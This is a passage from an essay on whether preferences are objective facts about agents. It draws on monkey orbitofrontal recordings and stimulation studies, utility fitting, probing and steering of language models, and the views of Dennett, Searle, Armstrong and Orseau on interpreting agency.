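It limits goals less directly, because the calculation above doesn't use the rewards. They matter only when the interpreter checks that the outputs are optimal. The machine never observes them, and Biehl and Virgo don't require anything physical to correspond to them. Adding 10 to every reward in the example leaves the machine's outputs optimal. Setting them all to zero does too, if any policy that ties for best counts as optimal. The attributed beliefs also don't have to be true of the machine's surroundings, only consistent. Even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it acts on a hidden world.

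These conditions are also demanding because the beliefs must follow Bayes' rule exactly. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that this leaves out systems that only approximate it, and they don't claim that their assumptions are realistic for living organisms. The table robot easily meets the conditions. An onlooker can interpret the state it enters after each offer as certainty about which fruits are on the counter, and choose rewards that rank apple above banana above cherry. The robot's outputs are then optimal, although the ranking is still nowhere inside it.

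Biehl and Virgo propose to call the *pair* of system and POMDP an agent. On that definition, the preference for apples belongs to the agent, but only because the agent includes the interpretation. The robot by itself is just a machine, and if two observers interpret it with different rewards, there are two different agents.

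## Has a preference variable been found in a brain or a language model?

Neuroscientists can record a monkey's neurons while it chooses between drinks, and can stimulate them with an electric current. A language model is a program trained to continue text, and when its developer publishes its internal numbers, anyone can read and change them. Researchers who study brains and researchers who study models both report finding something inside them that resembles a value.

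Three findings about a value are easy to confuse. A value is *decodable* if an observer can infer it from recordings of the system's internal activity. It has a *causal role* if changing it changes what the system chooses. It is a *common scale*, or common currency, if the system uses it to compare different kinds of things, such as juice, money and effort.

The fruit robots show that these can occur separately. The robot that counts wins and then erases them has decodable values with no causal role. A *pair robot* would store two numbers for each offer and take the fruit with the higher one. Apple might have a 5 against banana and a 2 against cherry. Editing the numbers for one pair changes the robot's choice between those two fruits but no other choice, and no number represents how good an apple is in general.

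| Robot | Decodable values | Editing them changes choices | One scale for all fruits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts wins, erases them, uses its table | Yes | No | Not used |
| Pair robot | Yes | Yes | No |
| Score robot | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Reading values from neurons

In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) gave monkeys choices between two juices in varying amounts, such as one drop of juice A or three drops of juice B. As the monkeys chose, they recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, which is at the front of the brain just above the eyes.

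A monkey that prefers juice A will still choose juice B if offered enough of it. If the monkey is offered one drop of A or three drops of B and picks each half the time, the experimenters count one drop of A as worth three of B. The onlooker measured the ticket robot's utilities the same way.

Real choices are noisy, so experimenters fit a curve to them. In a later study of the same brain region, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, used a formula that, leaving out a term for the order of the offers, is

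probability of choosing B = Φ(*a*₀ + *a*₁ log(*q*B/*q*A)).

Here *q*A and *q*B are the amounts on offer, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into a half. The monkey is therefore indifferent when *q*B/*q*A = exp(−*a*₀/*a*₁), and this ratio is the relative value of the juices. If *a*₀ is −2.2 and *a*₁ is 2, for example, the ratio is about 3. The monkey would then take B about 21% of the time when offered two drops of B for each drop of A, and about 72% when offered four.

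Padoa-Schioppa and Assad compared each neuron's firing with values inferred from the monkey's choices. Work on the region distinguishes three groups of cells. Some track the value of one of the juices on offer, others track the value of whichever juice the monkey chooses, and others signal only which juice it chooses. A chosen-value cell fires about as much for one drop of A as for three drops of B, though the taste and the amount differ. The firing also didn't depend on which side of the screen a juice appeared on or how the monkey moved to choose it.

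People's brains contain similar signals. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* (2023) describes recordings from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients, who repeatedly reported in an auction how much they valued various snacks. Activity at many sites, including some in the orbitofrontal cortex, rose with the value a patient put on a snack. Activity at other orbitofrontal sites depended on the value of snacks offered earlier.

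It is therefore well established that an observer can decode something closely related to value. It is less clear exactly what the neurons represent, because experimenters infer the values from behaviour before looking for them in the brain. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, point out that anything that influences choice will be correlated with values inferred from choice. For instance, valuable things attract more attention, and animals move more vigorously to get them.

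The neurons might also represent which option is on offer rather than how good it is. If so, in an experiment with three juices, some neurons would by chance fire most for the best juice and least for the worst. Hayden and Niv note that some neurons in the region fire more as value rises, but others fire less and most show no relation to value. They raise the same objection to a study in which a computer program used monkeys' brain activity to identify which of four amounts of juice, from 0.05 to 0.30 millilitres, was on offer. The program could have succeeded even if the brain represented the amounts as four separate things and did not place them on a scale.

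### Changing the values with a current

Ballesta and colleagues tested whether these neurons affect choice. Other researchers had selectively stimulated neurons that respond to movement in a particular direction. The same method could not isolate the neurons for one juice, because neurons for different juices are mixed together in the orbitofrontal cortex and a current reaches both kinds.

They avoided this problem by using a property called *range adaptation*. A neuron has a limited range of firing rates, which adjusts to cover the range of values offered in a session. Suppose the neurons for each juice can raise their firing rate by up to 20 spikes a second, and that in one session the value of A ranges from 0 to 4 and the value of B from 0 to 10. Each unit of value then adds 5 spikes a second for A and 2 for B. If a weak current adds 2 spikes a second to every neuron, it has the same effect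 as raising the value of A by 0.4 and the value of B by 1. The monkey should therefore choose B more often, and if the ranges are swapped, it should choose A more often.

The experimenters tested this in 97 sessions with two monkeys, applying a current of 50 microamperes on about half of the trials, chosen at random. The current biased choices towards the juice with the wider range of values, and in both monkeys the size of the effect varied with the difference between the ranges. In 33 cases the experimenters ran two sessions in a row with the same juices and the electrode left in place, changing only the amounts on offer, and the bias usually shifted as predicted. A current that only made the monkey look left, or like one flavour more, would not have produced this shift.

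Another experiment used stronger currents, of at least 100 microamperes, and showed the juices one after the other. In 29 sessions the current came on during the first offer, and the monkeys favoured the second. In 25 others it came on during the second offer, and they favoured the first and also chose less consistently. Ballesta and colleagues took this to mean that a strong current disrupts whichever value the brain is calculating at the time.

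The referees raised several good objections in the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper. One suspected that in the weak-current experiment the monkeys might be unable to process the offers and might fall back on the juice they had chosen most often. Ballesta and colleagues responded by analyzing only sessions in which the monkeys had chosen the two juices about equally often, and found an even larger bias.

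The strong-current experiment is harder to interpret. Another referee noted that strong currents can excite nerve fibres that only pass through a region, so the disruption might happen elsewhere. The referee also argued that if the brain compared the two values in the orbitofrontal cortex, it would have to hold the first value there during the second offer. The current should then disturb both values and produce little bias, but the bias was strong. Ballesta and colleagues replied that the neurons for the first offer do not keep firing until the second, and that the brain may store the first value in the connections between neurons or in another region. They conceded that they could not rule out an effect on passing fibres and did not claim to have settled where the comparison happens. A follow-up from the same group, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying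 economic choices* (2022), reports that weak stimulation can disrupt the comparison without altering the values of the offers.

These doubts are mostly about where the preference variable is located. The weak-current experiment is good evidence that activity in this region affects a monkey's choice between two juices in roughly the way a change in the juices' values would.

Results from rodents are more mixed. In optogenetics, researchers genetically alter neurons so that light can switch them off. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020) found the same three groups of cells in mice, and switching off the region made the mice's choices between juices less consistent. Passing fibres can't explain that result. But in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) switched off the inner part of the region in rats and saw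 no effect on the rats' choices between goods. The inactivation had clearly worked, because it disrupted the same rats' performance on another task that depends on the inner part. The researchers had earlier found that switching off the outer part didn't affect choices either.

Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, then found that rats did need part of the orbitofrontal cortex for an economic choice, along with a connected region deeper in the brain. The results may differ because the tasks required the animals to work out different things. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, argue that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced directly. Other recordings and optogenetic experiments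 in rats suggest that the region's value signals help the animal learn from rewards and do not drive the choice. So the region's causal role looks fairly secure in monkeys choosing between juices, but it can't be assumed for every animal or choice.

### Does the brain need a common scale?

Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can calculate values when it has to, but they deny that it normally chooses this way. A value, in their sense, is a single number for how much an item is worth. It doesn't depend on the alternatives, and the brain can compare it with the number for any other kind of good. Many neuroeconomists, who study how brains make economic choices, assume that such numbers exist.

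Many ways of choosing don't use a total value for each option. Someone looking for a flat could compare two flats on rent, pick the cheaper if the difference is large, and otherwise compare their size. In experiments where people can uncover one fact at a time, they tend to look at the same attribute across all the options. If they were calculating a total for each option, it would be more natural to finish with one option before starting on the next.

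About 20 features of a site matter to bees choosing where to build a hive, but a scout bee checks only three or four of them, and checks them badly. If it likes the site, it signals this to the others, and scouts for different sites recruit followers until one site wins. A scientist who measured the signals would find that they correlate with the site's overall value, even though no bee calculated it.

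A brain could also learn what to do without learning what anything is worth. In the *actor-critic* method from reinforcement learning, one part of the program, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect in a situation. When an action turns out better than the critic estimated, the other part, the actor, becomes more likely to repeat it. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Hayden and Niv point out that the actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always takes one of the best actions, but nobody could tell from its weights that the fourth action is just as good, or that two drops are better than one. The actor is then much like the table robot, and the critic is like the programmer who filled in the table.

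There is some evidence that people learn this way. In one experiment that Hayden and Niv describe, people learned which of two options gave a reward more often and, separately, which of two others gave a punishment less often. When they then had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one, which had been the right answer in its own pair. This makes sense if they had learned which option to pick, but it is hard to explain if they had learned what each option was worth.

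Neurons also sometimes behave like the pair robot. In an early study of the monkey orbitofrontal cortex, neurons responded weakly to an item when the alternative was better and strongly to the same item when the alternative was worse. A response that depends on the alternative looks more like the result of a comparison than like a value that goes into one. But in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) found that a neuron's response to a juice usually did not depend on which other juice was on offer. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that some studies found such stable responses, though they think most findings suggest that responses do depend on the alternative.

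Range adaptation could explain part of the disagreement, since a neuron that rescales its firing to suit the session will respond differently to the same juice on different days. It also complicates the idea of a common scale. In the example above, 10 spikes a second meant 2 units of value for juice A and 5 for juice B, so whatever part of the brain compares the juices must treat the same firing rate differently depending on which neurons it comes from. If it does, the scale lies in how the brain combines the signals rather than in the firing rates.

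Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016), in *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions*, found that when they changed which juices were available, neurons that had represented one juice came to represent another. An animal may face any number of goods in its life, so it would be useful for one circuit to represent whichever goods are available. But an observer who found a neuron that represents grape juice could not rely on it to do so after the available juices changed.

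Hayden and Niv propose testing whether a signal represents value, rather than something correlated with it, by checking whether it adds up. If one picture predicts 0.1 millilitres of juice, two such pictures together should produce about the same activity as a different picture that predicts 0.2 millilitres, even if the monkey has never seen that combination. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had tried this. It is a good test because a neuron that encoded only the identity of the pictures would fail it. But a neuron that encoded only the amount of juice would pass, so establishing a common scale would also require combining unlike goods, such as a little more juice with a longer wait.

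In people, the best evidence for a common scale comes from brain imaging. The review *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) lists studies in which activity in the same regions rises with the value of money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and beautiful scenery. In one study, activity in part of these regions also tracked the rate at which people would exchange money for a look at an attractive face. These results suggest a common scale, but each point in a brain image covers a very large number of neurons, so the neurons that respond to money may not be those that respond to faces. The review also expresses doubt about a common scale.

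The latest reply to the critics is *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026), by the psychiatrist and philosopher Chandra Sripada. He distinguishes a common currency used in deciding from one used in learning. This distinction addresses the actor-critic example. The actor's weights aren't values, but the critic has to add up gains and losses of different kinds to compute whether things went better than expected. Hayden and Niv themselves had conceded that reinforcement learning presupposes a common currency in this sense. Sripada also distinguishes a currency for comparing options from a higher-level one that could help to settle which of several psychological systems controls behaviour.

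This defence is plausible, but it weakens the claim. Economists and neuroscientists had supposed that a monkey compares two values and takes the higher. If the common currency is needed only for learning, a monkey could have used it to form habits and now choose without it. For monkeys choosing between two juices, decoding is established and a causal role is well supported. Whether monkeys or people choose by placing all kinds of goods on one scale remains open.

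### Fitting utilities to a language model

Language models are easier to interpret than monkeys in one respect, because we know how they choose words. To write the next word, a model calculates a score for every word or piece of a word it could produce, turns the scores into probabilities, and usually picks a word or piece at random according to those probabilities. So every language model has a common scale for words. The question here is whether it also has a common scale for the outcomes that the words describe.

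Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, approached this as a decision theorist might. They gave a model descriptions of two outcomes, asked which it preferred and made it pick one. After many such questions, they fitted a *random-utility model* to the answers. It treats the utility of an outcome *x* as varying randomly from one question to the next, around an average μ(*x*) and with variance σ²(*x*). The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

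Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ).

If the averages are 1 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should pick *x* about 73% of the time, because Φ(0.6) is about 0.73.

The models they tested included OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 models. A single set of utilities fitted the more capable models better. Chance is a poor explanation for this coherence, as it was for the orderly table for 20 fruits. But the coherence could come from the human writing the models learned from, in which people mostly agree that receiving money is better than losing it.

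Mazeika and colleagues also trained *probes* to predict the fitted utility of an outcome from a model's internal activity as it read the outcome's description. A probe is a simple formula, typically a weighted sum, that predicts some quantity from the numbers a model calculates as it reads a text. The predictions were better for larger models. Since the probe is applied to one outcome at a time, its output doesn't depend on the alternative, unlike the numbers in the pair robot.

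However, the researchers make many decisions in this procedure. They choose the outcomes and the wording, require an answer even if the model would decline, and decide how to combine answers when the options are presented in different orders. They also assume that the model's choices come from utilities with normally distributed noise. Finally, they train the probe to reproduce the fitted utilities. The procedure is a long version of the derivation *f*, followed by a search for its result inside the agent.

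A successful probe shows that the model's internal activity contains enough information to recover the utilities. This is unsurprising, because a model that understands a description of an outcome has to represent much of what makes people like or dislike it. Researchers could probably train another probe to predict how newspaper readers would rank the same outcomes, but that wouldn't show that the model uses those readers' preferences to choose. So the utilities can be decoded from the models in the study, but it doesn't follow that the models use what the probe decodes.

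Mazeika and colleagues changed one model's utilities by retraining it to choose as a simulated assembly of citizens would. But retraining can alter any part of a model, so this is closer to rewriting the table robot's table than to raising a single score.

### Wording and order

A fitted utility also means less if the choices depend on how the question is asked. In a related practice, researchers give language models surveys designed for people to find out which culture's values the models share. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind this practice: that the results reflect the model and not the design of the survey, that a model's agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts its agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a particular culture.

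Answers changed with the format of the questions, positions on some cultural dimensions did not predict positions on others, and models told to adopt a cultural perspective behaved erratically. These were surveys about values rather than forced choices between outcomes, so the findings don't refute *Utility Engineering*, but they are a reason to check every result of this kind with other wordings.

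Averaging over the order of the options is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a model picks outcome *x* 90% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The average is 70%, which corresponds to a utility difference of about 0.52 if the two variances add up to 1. The first order alone would give a difference of 1.28, and the second would give 0. A model that always picked the first option would average 50% on every pair, so the fitted utilities would make it appear perfectly coherent and indifferent between all outcomes.

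People's answers also depend on framing, as when the students put two prices on the same mug. If that doesn't prove that the students wanted nothing, similar results can't prove that a language model wants nothing. But such results do make it harder to say which set of fitted utilities a probe should find.

### Intervening on language models

To test whether a model uses a decoded value, researchers often use *steering*. They find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the value, then push the activity along that direction while the model runs.

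Of the 2026 experiments, the one closest to testing preferences between outcomes is in *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models*, which had language models play simple games with two possible actions. The paper identified a direction associated with the incentive to take one action over the other, then steered Qwen2.5, its instruction-tuned version Qwen2.5-Instruct and a Llama model along it. Steering changed how strongly the models favoured an action, but the effect was weak and appeared only in some games. In the two Qwen models, it was strongest where the incentive alone was enough to identify the preferred action. Steering the Qwen models equally hard in random directions did almost nothing, so the effect was not just a result of disturbing them.

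In one group of games, the three models already favoured the relevant action with probabilities of 0.65, 0.97 and 0.81 before any steering. The last two probabilities had little room to increase, so a small effect there does not necessarily mean that the incentive has a weak causal role. Still, the results establish only a modest causal role for incentives in these models. The researchers could also decode the incentive in a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, but did not test its causal role there.

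*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) uses choices that are simpler to control, between many numbers that are equally good answers to a question. It defines a model's preference as the way the model divides probability among those numbers in a given context. By this definition any language model has preferences, since it calculates those probabilities in order to write. To find out what produces them, the researchers changed a model's internal state and traced how the change led it to favour a different number. In one set-up, they ended the edit before the model processed a digit that the competing answers shared, so the visible text was the same and only the internal state differed.

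This explains how a preference that the researchers imposed can pass through the model. They do not explain where the model's natural preferences for numbers come from or identify the smallest circuit behind them. The mechanism may also be narrow. The researchers tried twelve new wordings and found part of the mechanism in one of them, and they have no evidence from later interventions for the other eleven.

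Qwen3-4B, a small language model, has preferences about word order, such as "men and women" over "women and men". *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe can read the strength of these preferences and that steering along the probe's direction changes them. In Turkish, where the model originally preferred the reverse order, steering weakened that preference. In Japanese and Chinese, the preference was already so close to certain that steering had little visible effect. So a graded preference in a language model can be decodable and causal, though preferring a phrase is very different from wanting something to happen.

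An experiment on grammar shows why researchers need to test both whether information is present in a model and whether the model uses it. Some verbs go more naturally with structures like "gave her the book", and others with structures like "gave the book to her". Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, found a direction for this bias in language models, and editing it changed which structures the models preferred. They also found signals a model could have used to measure how wrong its expectations had been, which would be useful for learning from the examples in a prompt. But the model didn't use those signals when it produced sentences. A probe alone would have suggested that the model used both kinds of information.

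An intervention that works in one setting may not work in another. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes steering a model's answers to questions about consciousness and about chakras, first with an empty prompt and then within a long conversation. Steering had similar effects in both settings for the questions about consciousness, but opposite effects for those about chakras. A direction that raises a value in one conversation could therefore lower it in another, whereas raising the score robot's number for cherries always strengthens its preference for them.

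Researchers can also edit the text in which language models do much of their reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested agents that reason in writing before they act. Inserting a sentence supporting an action raised the average probability of the agent's current favourite from 0.757 to 0.989, while a neutral sentence changed the favourite in only 9.6% of cases. The text had less effect once the agent strongly preferred an action. The written reasoning therefore partly determines the choice, and an observer who looks for the preference only in the model's internal activity could miss this influence.

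Researchers have shown that utilities can be decoded from open language models of GPT-4o's generation, and that some narrower quantities, including incentives in Qwen2.5 and Llama, play a causal role. They have not shown that any of these models has a common scale for outcomes, and the results can't be carried over to the more capable models released since. A direct test would be to raise a model's internal value for one outcome, such as a free holiday, and see whether the model becomes more willing to trade money, time and other goods for it, by the amounts the fitted utilities predict. The same edit would have to work under different wordings and with the options in either order.

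## Can preferences that depend on an interpretation be facts about the agent?

Three diners pay £10, £12 and £38. Their average bill is £20, although none of them paid £20 and nobody has calculated it. An onlooker has to calculate the average to find it, but can't choose the result. So a number can depend on a calculation that only an onlooker performs and still be a fact about the bills.

Preferences are like this once an onlooker has settled on a derivation *f*, but onlookers can choose which *f* to use. The diners' median bill is £12, which is just as much a fact as the mean of £20. If two people disagree about whether the "typical" bill is £12 or £20, looking at the bills again won't help them, but asking what they want the number for might. A restaurant owner expecting a hundred diners like these should use the mean and predict takings of £2,000, while a student wondering what his dinner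 will probably cost should use the median.

An instrumentalist can treat preferences in the same way. The robot ranks the apple first if we count wins and the cherry first if we count losses, and on this view there is nothing more to know about which fruit it prefers. A realist has to explain why one of these derivations is better without appealing only to the observer's purpose.

### Dennett's patterns

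Dennett held that some descriptions pick out patterns in what a system does and others don't. In "True Believers" (1981), he wrote that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether AI systems can fare well or badly, takes this line as the core of his view.

The condition that the stance predicts *well* excludes many interpretations. Dennett noted that one could explain why a lectern never moves by saying that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. But this adds no predictive power, because anyone who says it already knew that the lectern would stay put. The same objection applies to the claim that the robot fears doom if it leaves its table.

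Dennett also imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict events on Wall Street from the movements of particles. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, they predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. They don't need to suppose that he wants the shares. If desires were only a convenience for predictors as limited as people, the Martians would be missing nothing.

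Dennett thought Martians who followed only the particles would be missing something "perfectly objective". The broker could have dialled with his other hand, or another broker could have placed the order, and the effect on the market would have been the same. The Martians can predict this order correctly without seeing what it has in common with all the others that would have had the same effect. Dennett claims only that this pattern is there to discover, and the Martians could discover it, very laboriously, by running their physics again for each alternative and noticing that the prices always come out the same.

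In "Real Patterns" (1991) he said more about what a pattern is. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody finds a centre of gravity by cutting a chair open, but physicists have good uses for the idea. He contrasted it with the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he had ever lost, a point that is equally well defined and of no use to anyone. (The 16 letters in the table robot's stored words are a fact of the second kind.)

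Dennett's main example is a picture of 900 black and white dots. Transmitting it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular bars, a short rule is enough, and if some dots have been flipped at random, the sender can transmit the rule with a list of corrections. By a standard formula from information theory, the corrections take about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong, 422 for 10%, 730 for 25%, and 900 for 50%, when the bars have disappeared and the rule saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody ever thinks of that description.

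This definition suits preferences because it doesn't require them to fit everything an agent does. A woman who likes tea may order coffee one day in ten, and "she likes tea" is still a real pattern in her orders. The orderly table robot with 20 fruits also has a ranking under this definition, because the ranking is much shorter than the table. It would have one even if nobody had ever counted a win. With three fruits, the ranking is less than half a bit shorter than the table, so there is hardly any pattern.

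But the data may contain more than one pattern. Dennett described two onlookers who see different patterns in the same person because one prefers a simple description that treats much of the behaviour as noise and the other prefers a complicated one that treats less of it as noise. He allowed that their predictions might differ, that both might be right often enough to be worth listening to, and that there might be no deeper fact to settle which of them has described the person's real beliefs. So although he was a realist about the patterns, he was close to an instrumentalist about the choice between them.

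The philosopher David Lewis was less willing to leave the matter open. He imagined a man called Karl about whom we know only the physical facts. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the task as using those facts to solve for Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Lewis was replying to Donald Davidson, who had started from facts about behaviour. Lewis proposed constraints on the solution. For example, Karl should mostly believe what his evidence supports, and his actions should make sense given his beliefs and desires. If two perfect solutions disagreed, Lewis would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this a credo and did not offer a proof.

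Lewis's constraints and Dennett's stance both exclude the reversed ranking. Dennett's onlooker begins by deciding to treat the system as rational, and a robot that always takes the fruit it likes least is not rational. Excluding the reversed ranking seems right, but the exclusion depends on the onlooker's assumption of rationality and not on brevity, since the reversed ranking is just as short. Dennett defended the assumption for living things by arguing that natural selection tends to weed out creatures that pursue what harms them, and one could argue something similar about robots and their designers. But these reasons to expect an agent to be rational come from outside the pattern in its choices.

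### Searle's thirsty lawn

The philosopher John Searle thought that accounts like Dennett's miss the difference between having a desire and behaving as if one had it. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he distinguished features that are intrinsic to the world from those that are observer-relative. A mountain's mass is intrinsic because the mountain would have it even if nobody had ever existed, whereas being a bathtub is observer-relative because it depends on people using the object as one.

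Searle classed thirst as intrinsic. "I am thirsty" can be literally true of a person, while "my lawn is thirsty" is only a figurative way of saying that the grass needs water. He warned that if acting as if one had a desire were enough to have it, everything would have a mind. Even water running downhill could count as trying to reach the bottom by cleverly choosing the easiest way.

Searle classed computation as observer-relative. He said that the wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time, so an onlooker could describe the wall as running WordStar. But the onlooker can find the match only after the molecules have moved, which weakens the example. In the score robot, by contrast, a programmer can change the cherry's number and know in advance which choices will change. Searle allowed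 that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but he thought that calling a physical process a computation would still be an interpretation.

In a 1987 essay, "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", Dennett replied that people have no intrinsic desires or beliefs of the kind Searle describes. His example is a vending machine that accepts American quarters and is moved to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. The state the machine enters when it accepts a coin used to mean that it had received a quarter. It now means that it has received the Panamanian coin, because its new owners use the machine to detect that coin. Everyone agrees that the machine's states get their meaning from what people use it for. Dennett argued that human states get their meaning in much the same way, with natural selection in place of the owners, and that in borderline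 cases no hidden inner fact determines what a person really means.

Searle seems right that thirst is more than a pattern in drinking, because it also feels like something. Joe's feelings about the cake are just as real: he feels drawn to it and later feels regret. But these feelings don't give a ranking of cake and fruit until somebody decides how to weigh them. Someone could therefore agree with Searle about thirst and still hold that a complete ranking of outcomes is constructed by an observer.

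Searle also made an argument that helps his opponents. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he pointed out that an object is a screwdriver only because people treat it as one, but anyone who takes it for a spoon is still mistaken. So a feature can depend on observers in general even though any particular observer can be wrong about it.

### Predicting people and satisfying them

In his 2019 post *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong claimed that an agent's having certain preferences is "not a fact about the world" but an interpretation that somebody chooses for some purpose. He was answering a commenter who accepted that simplicity can't distinguish a planner and reward function from the same pair with both reversed. The commenter thought simplicity might still distinguish a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who pursues bad outcomes and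 reliably fails. Armstrong replied that people instinctively take the same stance towards one another and towards themselves, which makes the stance feel like part of the world.

The screwdriver example suggests that this conclusion is too quick, because an interpretation made for a purpose can still be wrong. Armstrong's point about purposes is harder to answer. People take Dennett's intentional stance to predict behavior, but they take the preference stance to find out what somebody wants and give it to them. The best description for one purpose need not be the best for the other. The manager of Joe's cafeteria may predict him well with the rule that he buys whatever is at eye level, but if Joe's sister is buying him lunch, she can't use that rule to decide what to get. Since Dennett's patterns count as real because they are short and predictive, his account supports the manager's description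 and may not help the sister.

Armstrong also suggested why the two jobs feel like one. People predict others partly by imagining what they would do in their place. He suspects that our goals, our ideas about our goals and our ability to predict people evolved together, so that guessing what someone wants also helps us predict what they will do. This would make such guesses easy for us even when they are complex. "Thor is angry" feels like a simple explanation of thunder, but a program that contained a mind capable of anger would be much more complex than one that contained the laws of electromagnetism.

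Armstrong concluded that a superintelligent machine could have every video feed in the world, predict people perfectly and still decide that they are fully rational. "It would not be wrong," he wrote. That is true of its predictions, but Armstrong also wants the preference stance to identify preferences that a helper could satisfy, and a helper who gave people whatever they reached for might leave many of them unhappy. If that counts as a failure, something about those people makes it one, even though a record of their behaviour doesn't show what that something is.

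The commenter who gave the hockey example in 2020 thought that prediction alone was a reason to separate goals from the rest, and also mentioned new information. Suppose a man on his way to a tea shop hears that it has closed. Someone who knows that he wants tea can guess that he will look for another café, while someone who knows only his usual route has no basis for a guess. Armstrong doubted that this division would be simple without a human theory of mind. He sketched an optimistic scenario, in which a few assumptions about what preferences are like would let a program divide a human brain into plausible parts, and a pessimistic one, in which beliefs, preferences and biases are so tangled that the program could not separate them even with many examples.

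The commenter seems to be right that separating out the goal saves work for any predictor, human or machine. However, an entry for "which net" would work equally well in a description in which the hockey team hates scoring and is terrible at avoiding it. The example gives any predictor a reason to track the net, but not to record that the team *wants* to score there.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. An onlooker can describe a system as a *device*, by saying how it responds to each input, or as an *agent*, by saying what it is trying to achieve. The onlooker considers many possible devices and many possible agents, and works out how probable the observed behaviour would be on average if the system were one of the devices (*M*d) or one of the agents (*M*g). If both kinds start out equally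 likely, Bayes' rule gives

probability that the system is an agent = *M*g / (*M*d + *M*g).

They use three examples from Dennett to show what this should achieve. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws are simpler. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, contains a network that plays well without looking ahead. Describing this network as an agent that wants to win at go is simpler than describing it as a device, which takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

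The experiments used a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices choose each move based on the last move and the kind of square in front of them. The agents take the shortest route to one of the balloons. Both can make mistakes, and the calculation averages over their error rates. The table's results are negative logarithms of probability, so a lower number means a better explanation. A difference of *d* between the two columns means odds of *e* to the power *d* in favour of the lower one.

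| What the triangle does | As a device | As an agent | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | About 300 million to 1 for device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | About 900 to 1 for agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | About 100,000 to 1 for agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | About 12 to 1 for device |
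| Changes balloons, if agents have one goal each | 64.5 | 92.1 | About a trillion to 1 for device |
| Changes balloons, if agents may change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | About 700 trillion to 1 for agent |

In the last two rows the triangle takes the same path. An observer who assumes that agents never change their goals is almost certain that the triangle is a device, while one who allows for such changes is even more certain that it is an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept that the question is relative to the observer, who brings prior knowledge and a limited ability to use each kind of description. Even so, the second observer is better placed than the first, because the second has an explanation at 30.3 and the first's best is 64.5. If they met, the first would have good reason to switch.

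The onlooker also learns little from a high agency score about where the goal is. The experimenter can dictate the triangle's moves, so the triangle may have no more of a goal than a chess piece does. The odds of 900 to 1 are evidence that somebody or something chose the path in order to reach the balloon.

The calculation also depends on whether the onlooker counts computing time. To consider every possible device, an onlooker can include every computer program and give shorter programs more weight. Some of those programs can plan. If a general planning program takes 1,000 bits to write, then any agent can also be described as a device, made of the planner and the goal, and that description is only about 1,000 bits longer. So for an onlooker who ignores computing time, as the Martians can, calling a system an agent never gains more than that fixed amount over calling it a device, however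 long they watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices that take a long time to run. Because this penalty doesn't cover the computation agents use to plan, everything might start to look like an agent, so they propose counting the length of each goal twice to compensate. Both changes are sensible, but they are choices about how the onlooker scores descriptions.

Xu and Rivera, who built on this work, take the intentional stance to imply that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. That is hard to reconcile with Dennett's remark that the Martians would miss something objective. Dennett's claim that the short description exists for anyone to find is compatible with Orseau and colleagues' claim that its usefulness to an observer depends on what else the observer can compute.

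### A governor that expects sixty revolutions a minute

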